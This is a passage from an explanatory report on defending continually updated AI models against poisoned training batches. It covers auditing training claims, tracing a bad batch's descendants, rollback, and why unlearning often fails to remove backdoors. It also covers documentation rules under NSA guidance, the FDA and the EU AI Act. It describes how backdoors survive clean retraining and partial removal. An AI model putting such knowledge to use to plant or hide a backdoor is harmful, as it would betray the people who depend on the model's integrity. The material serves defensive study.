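The method worked on a model with 7 billion weights, where the auditor caught a false report after accepting seven other steps. Across models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. Exact repeats require the supplier to turn off some shortcuts that speed up training, which made training the 7-billion-weight model take 13% to 50% longer. The auditor also needs matching hardware and software, and access to the training data and weights.

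Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that disclosure by letting a supplier prove mathematically, without revealing the private data, that it carried out a computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, by the same team (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), reports that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step update would take 34 to 69 hours, which is fast enough for weekly updates but too slow for updates every five hours.

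*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step and ties the result to a dataset the supplier fixed in advance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation by leaving out the training steps. Its proof shows only how the finished weights perform on text that an auditor chose after the supplier committed to those weights. The proof takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, but it can't show which data the supplier used.

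| Method | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training in protected hardware (Spoczynski and colleagues) | Under 8% more training time | Relies on the hardware being secure |
| Memorisation tests and some retraining (Choi and colleagues) | From 1.3% of the training computation | Misses small changes to the data |
| Exact repeats of chosen steps (Xia and colleagues) | 13% to 50% more training time, plus the repeats | May not choose a false step |
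| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 1,000 times the step itself for one system | Too slow for frequent updates |

All these methods can expose a supplier that lies about its data, but somebody still has to screen the data because none of them protects against a supplier that honestly records a poisoned batch. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude that case.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

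An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could break today's most common signature methods and forge a supplier's signature on a model or an old record. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to use quantum-resistant signatures for datasets used in training, fine-tuning and learning from feedback. They also recommended that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of all changes.

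At the start of December 2026, US officials called for a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). In the same week, NIST said it remained confident in its own standards after assessing a separate new attack on some of the mathematics behind quantum-resistant methods.

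Signatures on lineage records must stay trustworthy for as long as anyone uses a descendant of the model, which could be many years. The company can ask its supplier to use a quantum-resistant method to sign new records and re-sign old ones. A hash-based log also helps, because known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken common signatures. If independent witnesses saved the log's root hash before anyone could forge signatures, a record under that root is still good evidence.

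### Finding every descendant of a bad batch

Four weeks after version 12, the supplier discovers that batch 12 was poisoned. Version 12 had passed all five steps of the company's check because the files, signature and attestation were genuine.

Together, the attestations form a lineage graph, in which each item points to the items it was made from. To find everything the bad batch may have affected, the supplier marks whatever it made directly from batch 12, then whatever it made from those items, and continues until it finds nothing new.

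| Item | Made from | Descends from batch 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | Version 10 and batch 11 | No |
| Version 12 | Version 11 and batch 12 | Yes |
| Replay store since week 12 | A sample of every batch | Yes |
| Versions 13 to 16 | The version before, a new batch and the replay store | Yes |
| Adapter A | Version 11 and the company's own code | No |
| Adapter B | Version 14 and the company's own code | Yes |
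| Small autocomplete model | A different base model and answers written by version 15 | Yes |

The first round of the search finds version 12 and the replay store. The second finds versions 13 to 16, and the third finds adapter B and the autocomplete model. The autocomplete model contains none of the assistant's weights, so its only link to the bad batch is the text it learned from. If nobody recorded which model wrote that text, the search will miss the autocomplete model.

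The supplier can't see adapter B either if the company trained it privately, so the supplier has to tell its customers which versions are affected, and they have to search their own records. Adapter A is not a descendant, but the company may be running it on version 16, which is a descendant.

A descendant may not have the hidden behaviour, because it may have faded. The search produces a list of items to replace or investigate. On public hubs, the list can include many other people's work. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them had fine-tuned descendants, 419 in total, but 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face used at least one flagged model. Ajibode and colleagues found that many developers don't trace lineage beyond the immediate parent, so they would miss such links.

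Sometimes the supplier knows about the bad behaviour but not which batch caused it. If it has an input that reveals the behaviour and has kept its old versions, it can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on until it finds the first bad version. Six tests are enough for 52 weekly versions. This assumes the behaviour stays once it appears. If it may have faded and returned, the supplier has to test every version.

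Tracing is harder within a batch. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues tried to trace one poisoned test example back to the training data responsible. Even the most advanced standard methods for estimating each example's influence did not do this reliably.

### Going back, retraining or unlearning

The supplier has three ways to undo the damage.

| Option | What it needs | Main drawback |
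|---|---|---|
| Return to version 11 | A saved copy of version 11 with all its files | Loses five weeks of improvements |
| Retrain from version 11 without batch 12 | Version 11, batches 13 to 16 and a clean replay store | Repeats four updates, and any undetected poison comes back |
| Unlearn batch 12 in version 16 | Usually the poisoned examples or the trigger | Often removes only part of the effect |

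Returning to an earlier version is the fastest option and the only one sure to remove everything learned from batch 12. The company should also block the hashes of versions 12 to 16. The signatures on those versions remain valid, so a server that checks only signatures would accept them again.

Retraining keeps most of the improvements, but it works only if the supplier has found all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. This is plausible because some backdoors need only a small number of examples. If an attacker planted 1,250 poisoned documents and the supplier found 80% of them, 250 would remain.

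A supplier that uses continual learning can avoid part of this problem by dropping all of batch 12, including the examples that look harmless. That loses a week's data and still fails if the attacker also poisoned other batches.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. Some reverse the training steps on the bad examples, while others weaken the weights most important to those examples or train further on clean data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. They gave the methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None of the methods removed all the kinds of poison tested.

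The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But further training usually failed against attacks on chosen inputs. Reversing the training steps helped against those attacks on the classifier, but not on GPT-2. In the 1,250-image test, reversing the steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

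Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effects of poisoned examples are hard to undo. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more training. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, much as later clean updates can leave a backdoor's weights unchanged.

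The team also found that most of the methods passed a standard test of unlearning, which checks for signs that the model retains information about the deleted examples. A more sensitive test showed that those examples still influenced the model. A supplier's report that its unlearning passed the standard test is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

*MUBox* (2025) reports that the success of unlearning varies with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner has identified the poisoned data. When the owner has identified only some of it, existing methods get worse quickly once the known share falls below 80%, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

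One exception is a method in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated data was known. It weakens the weights that matter most to the known bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, reducing the model's average accuracy loss from 5.7% to 1.4%. In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the original method did not fully remove subtler attacks.

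Knowing the trigger helps most in removing a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests unlearning on five backdoored language models. With accurately recovered triggers, unlearning reduced the backdoors' success rates to between 0% and 5.1%, but with poorly recovered triggers the rates stayed between 39% and 100%. A competing method lowered one model's score on a general-knowledge test from 40% to 12%. Searching the weights for triggers, as Khilar does, could therefore help with repair as well as detection.

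For the coding assistant, the safest course is to go back to version 11 at once and use it until the supplier has retrained. Unlearning makes more sense when no clean version exists, and the company should then test the resulting model as if it came from an untrusted supplier.

### Why continual learning makes recovery expensive

Each version released before the supplier discovers a bad update adds another update to redo. If the discovery takes four weeks, a supplier that updates weekly has four updates to redo, while one that updates every five hours has over 130.

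The later batches may not be clean either. If the supplier trains on users' ratings, batches 13 to 16 contain ratings of answers written by poisoned versions. Retraining on them could bring back part of the behaviour the supplier wanted to remove. None of these studies measured this effect, but a cautious supplier would screen those batches again or collect new ratings with the clean version.

Many continual-learning methods discard each batch after use, so the old data often no longer exists. The NSA and its partners also accept that organisations may need to delete old material. The hash of a deleted batch still identifies it in the lineage graph, but developers cannot retrain a model from the hash alone.

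Storing the old models is expensive too. At one byte per weight, a version with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, so saving a version every five hours for a year would take about 1,750 terabytes. A supplier that saves one version a week needs only about 52 terabytes, but it could lose up to an extra week of updates when it goes back to an earlier version.

Unlearning also works less well in a sequence of updates. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, taught an image classifier 20 tasks and asked it to unlearn some of them along the way. With every existing method they tracked, unlearning one task sharply reduced the model's accuracy on another task it was supposed to keep. The model later unlearned that second task too, but its accuracy on the task partly recovered as it learned new, similar ones, even though the researchers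 had deleted the task's examples from the replay store. This recovery occurred with every method except one that had already ruined the model. The experiment used ordinary tasks rather than backdoors, but a supplier should still test for the bad behaviour after every later update as well as after the repair.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing concepts from an image generator one after another moved its weights much further than removing them all at once, even with a similar number of training steps. A supplier that finds bad batches one by one may therefore do better to start again from a clean version of the model than to keep repairing the latest one.

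A supplier can make a bad batch easier to remove by keeping what the model learns from each batch separate. Adhikari and colleagues describe the simplest design, which uses a separate model for each task and unlearns a task by deleting its model. Their own system stores much less because it uses one network to generate the weights for every task. To unlearn a task, it trains that network to produce random weights for the task, which requires none of the old data.

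The coding assistant's supplier could try something similar by training a separate adapter on top of version 11 each week and combining the adapters when the assistant runs. It could then delete the adapter for week 12 without changing the others. But each adapter would be trained without building on earlier weeks' training, and the supplier would have to test every new combination.

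## Written documentation of each update and what the rules require

The signed records for version 12 identify its input and output files, but not what the supplier was trying to change. The company with the coding assistant needs that in writing too, so it can tell which changes are unexpected.

### Declaring a change before anyone looks for it

An engineer who compares versions 11 and 12 of a model will find many differences, most of them expected results of training. A written declaration from the supplier helps the engineer identify undeclared changes, such as the new version sending requests to a different server. It also helps the engineer notice when a declared change is missing. If the supplier lists 100,000 examples about a new library but the model answers questions about that library no better than before, the supplier may have trained it on something else.

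Suppose that one update in 1,000 has a backdoor that changes where requests go, and that 30% of harmless updates also change this for ordinary reasons. An engineer who sees such a change then has about a 0.3% chance of looking at a backdoor. Now suppose that suppliers have to declare these changes in advance, and that only 2% of harmless updates contain an undeclared one. The chance that an undeclared change comes from a backdoor is

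0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%

The engineer's test is the same in both cases, but the declaration makes its result about fourteen times more informative.

The supplier has to make the declaration before the company examines the update. Otherwise the supplier can wait for the company's questions and describe whatever the engineers found as intended. An honest supplier might do this too, since people easily find reasons for a result they already know about. Bulut's experiment showed that a brief that allows a redirect can hide it almost completely, so one sentence added late could undo the review. The supplier can prevent doubts about when the brief was written by entering it in the append-only log before training starts.

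### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

Developers already have several standard documents for models and data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a datasheet for each dataset in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A bill of materials, borrowed from ordinary software, lists a product's components in a machine-readable format.

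| Document | Questions it answers | What goes out of date first |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why did somebody make this dataset? What is in it, how did they collect and label it, and who maintains it? | Number of examples, collection dates, list of sources |
| Model card | What is the model for? What data did developers train and test it on, how well did it do, and where does it fail? | Test scores, training data, known limitations |
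| AI bill of materials | Which models, datasets and programs does the system contain, in which versions, and which came from which? | Versions, hashes, the parent model |

The two main formats for bills of materials both cover AI. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. A supplier can use them to state which datasets it trained and tested a model on, the training settings, and how it updates each dataset. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. A model's entry can include a model card and list the models it descends from. Adoption seems to be at an early stage, since the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) describes bills of materials for AI as still emerging.

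All three documents describe a component at one moment, so continual learning makes them wrong unless somebody revises them with each update. A program will catch a bill of materials that still lists version 11's hash, because the hash won't match version 12. But a model card that still gives version 11's score on security questions won't look wrong. An out-of-date card can therefore be worse than an empty one, because the reader has no reason to run the test again.

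A supplier can avoid many of these errors by letting its training software fill in the hashes, dates and settings. People still have to write the entries that need judgement, such as the purpose of the update and its known limitations.

### Gaps in the documents on model hubs

Developers often leave out of model cards the information that an update review needs most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty.

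Popular components have better documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) studied 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. An adopter who needs an unusual dataset, such as one about a rare programming language, can expect less documentation.

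Notes about changes are also incomplete. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were not reflected in either the version name or the documentation. For those changes, adopters had no description to check the new weights against.

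Developers used 148 different practices for naming versions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in major and minor releases. A company that tests major versions thoroughly and minor ones lightly would be relying on a distinction that suppliers don't reliably make.

These counts are from 2024, and practice may have improved since. But in 2026 Liu and Tsai found that none of the popular quantised models they examined came with a full record of its software environment, which suggests that large gaps remain. Counts of completed sections also don't show whether the contents are true.

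### A record for version 12

An update record can be short. The one below covers version 12 of the coding assistant, and its last column shows who makes each entry and when.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Add support for version 4 of the library. No change to password handling, to security checks or to the servers that generated code contacts | Company and supplier, before training |
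| Expected changes | At least 80% of library questions right, up from 70%. At most 2 of 100 security answers newly wrong | Company and supplier, before training |
| Exact versions | Made from version 11. Tokeniser and chat template the same as in version 11. Hash of every file attached | Supplier's software, during training |
| Data sources and dates | Batch 12, collected 16–22 March: 150,000 examples from the public web, 30,000 from users' ratings, 20,000 by the supplier's staff. Replay: 50,000 examples from batches 1 to 11 | Supplier's software, during training |
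| Share from untrusted sources | 225,000 of 250,000 examples, or 90% | Supplier's software, during training |
| Training settings | Full fine-tune, one pass over the data, learning rate 0.00001 | Supplier's software, during training |
| Tests run | Library: 250 of 300 right. Security: 91 of 100 right, 1 newly wrong | Company, after delivery |
| Version to return to | Version 11. All files saved, and a trial reload worked | Company, before release |
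| Approver | Head of security engineering, 26 March | Company, before release |

The share of examples from untrusted sources depends on how the supplier counts replayed examples. Of the 50,000 examples in this record, 45,000 originally came from the web or from users. If the supplier counted replayed examples as its own because they came from its own store, the untrusted share would fall from 90% to 72%, and each poisoned example would be counted as trusted after one week.

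Suppose an intruder in the supplier's systems replaces the chat template after training but before release. The supplier's release software signs whatever files are in the folder, so the altered template gets a valid signature. But the update's record lists the template as unchanged from version 11. The company hashes the template it received, compares it with version 11's hash and finds the change within seconds, without having to work out what the new template does.

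The record would not have exposed the poisoning in batch 12. If 250 of the web examples were poisoned, they would make up 0.1% of the training data, and every entry above would still be true. The supplier did collect 150,000 examples from the web that week, and the tests didn't contain the trigger. The 90% figure is a reason to screen the batch, but it is about the same in a clean week.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

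The NSA wrote its 2025 guidance on data security with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends practices but is not law. It calls for renewed verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. For a supplier that retrains every five hours, this would mean about 1,750 rounds of checks a year, which is practical only if software does most of the checking. The agencies also want organisations to protect the new data and feedback as strictly as the original training data.

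The agencies treat poor documentation as a security risk in its own right. Metadata describes a dataset's structure, purpose and collection. If it is missing, developers can misread the data, and an attacker who alters the metadata can endanger the system without changing the training examples. The guidance therefore recommends checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training.

The agencies also suggest that adopters consider requiring a formal certificate from their suppliers stating that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. The supplier of version 12 could have signed such a certificate honestly, because it didn't yet know about batch 12. More usefully, the agencies recommend that suppliers describe how they filter their data and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. The company could compare that evidence with its own results.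 But the agencies admit that prescribing exact filtering methods for very large datasets is impractical for now.

In May 2025, the agencies advised adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are only a few, so that the model "forgets" them. That advice looks weaker now, because Souly and colleagues found later that year that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models trained on very different amounts of clean text.

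The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to write security requirements and each side's responsibilities into their agreements with suppliers. It also suggests periodically testing live models, especially those that use continuous learning, against expected or historical results. An organisation can compare against historical results only if it kept them, which is a practical reason to record results with each update.

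### Change-control plans for medical devices

Under US medical-device rules, the maker of an AI device can declare planned changes in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. The final guidance of August 2025 recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

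Consider a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs:

- The description might state that the maker will retrain the program every three months on new photographs from the same types of camera.
- The protocol would cover where the photographs come from, how the maker retrains and tests the program, and how hospitals receive the new version. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices*, which describes an earlier version of the guidance, lists these same four subjects: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
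- The impact assessment would weigh the benefits, such as finding more cancers, against the risks, such as more false alarms.

If the maker wanted the program to detect a different disease, that change would be outside the plan. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new application, and includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

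The plan is a stronger declaration than a supplier's ordinary release note because an outside body reviews it before the maker changes anything. But it is mainly about whether the device stays safe and effective. A poisoned batch of photographs could train the program to miss cancers whenever a particular mark appears in the corner, and the program could still pass every test in the protocol. A maker worried about poisoning should therefore use the data-management part to specify how it will screen each batch.

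### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules specifically for systems that keep learning, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include certain products, such as medical devices, and systems in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A system that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while an ordinary coding assistant probably would not. The duties below fall on a high-risk system's provider, the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name. They are taken from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

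| Provision | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It covers how the version relates to earlier ones, any pre-trained parts from third parties, the origin of the training data, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life |
| Article 13(3)(c) | Tell the organisations that use the system which changes the provider fixed in advance |
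| Article 15(4) | If the system goes on learning, eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs |
| Article 15(5) | Where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components |
| Article 18 | Keep the documentation until 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Article 20 | If the system doesn't comply, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it where applicable |

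Article 15(4) is about feedback loops. For example, if recruiters mostly interview the applicants whom the system ranks highest, and the provider trains the next version on the recruiters' choices, the system will learn from its own earlier rankings. A small bias can then grow with each update.

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 treats unintentional problems as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. In continual learning, the two can be hard to tell apart. If users' ratings push a model towards insecure code, the cause may be a feedback loop, an attack like the one Hillel and colleagues simulated, or both. One process for both kinds of problem would be safest, because a provider that first has to establish intent may respond too late. Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires "consistent" performance throughout a system's "lifecycle"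 but defines neither term. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy may change from one update to the next.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed before release and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation (2024 text, reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws).

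The provider of the recruitment system could therefore plan monthly retraining within stated limits on accuracy and avoid a new assessment each month. If it later offered the same system for deciding whom to dismiss, it would need a new assessment. It would presumably also need one if poisoned ratings planted a hidden preference during the planned retraining, because the provider didn't fix that change in advance, but it won't ask for an assessment of a change it hasn't noticed.

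### When the EU rules apply

Providers do not yet have to meet most of these duties because the amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements in the table will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect for now because the assessment it governs is a check against requirements that don't apply yet. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

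Frequent updates can affect which systems the Act covers. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital of the 2024 Act, which is not strictly binding, equates such a change with a substantial modification. Routine retraining might not qualify, but replacing the base model could bring an old system under the Act. The provider would need records from before and after the relevant date to show which kind of change it made. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

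The technical standards that are meant to specify these duties in detail are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

Providers will also have to monitor their systems after release. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. The amendments kept the duty but dropped a planned mandatory template. The European Commission must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

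### Cost, false declarations and plans that are too broad

Documentation takes time, and critics think the EU already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. The amendments did reduce some of the work. For example, they extended the simplified technical documentation form, which the 2024 Act offered to small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

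The time spent on update records depends mainly on how often a person has to write one. If the entries that need judgement take half an hour per update, weekly updates take 26 hours a year, while updates every five hours take about 876, nearly half of one employee's working year. A supplier that updates this often could write one brief for a whole class of updates, have software check each version against it, and involve a person only when a version falls outside the limits. That would take far less staff time, but the process would depend more on how precisely the supplier words the brief.

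A malicious supplier might also declare clean data that it never used, or write a brief that permits its own attack, perhaps by stating that the update "may change server addresses for compatibility". The company can reduce the second risk by writing the list of forbidden changes itself, since it knows which servers its code should contact and an honest supplier has little reason to object. False entries about training are harder to expose, because the company can check the files and repeat the tests but usually can't see the data. It would need an auditor to repeat some of the training steps, or another method for checking training records. A signed false statement is at least useful evidence in a later dispute, which may deter a supplier with a reputation to lose but would hardly deter an anonymous account like Mir2k.

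Even an honest plan is too vague to help if it says only that an update "improves overall quality", because no test result could contradict it. A limit such as "at most 2 of 100 security answers newly wrong" would stop an update with 32 such answers, even if its average score stayed the same. A company can test a draft plan by listing a few changes it would not accept and checking whether the wording rules them out.

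Regulators face the same problem with plans for future changes. The FDA reviews each plan before authorising it and, according to Mondaq, encourages makers to ask early whether their intended changes are suitable for such a plan. The EU requires a detailed description, but for most of the listed high-risk uses, Article 43(2) has the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. A provider that describes its future changes too broadly might therefore hear no objection until an authority asks for the documentation, possibly after many updates.
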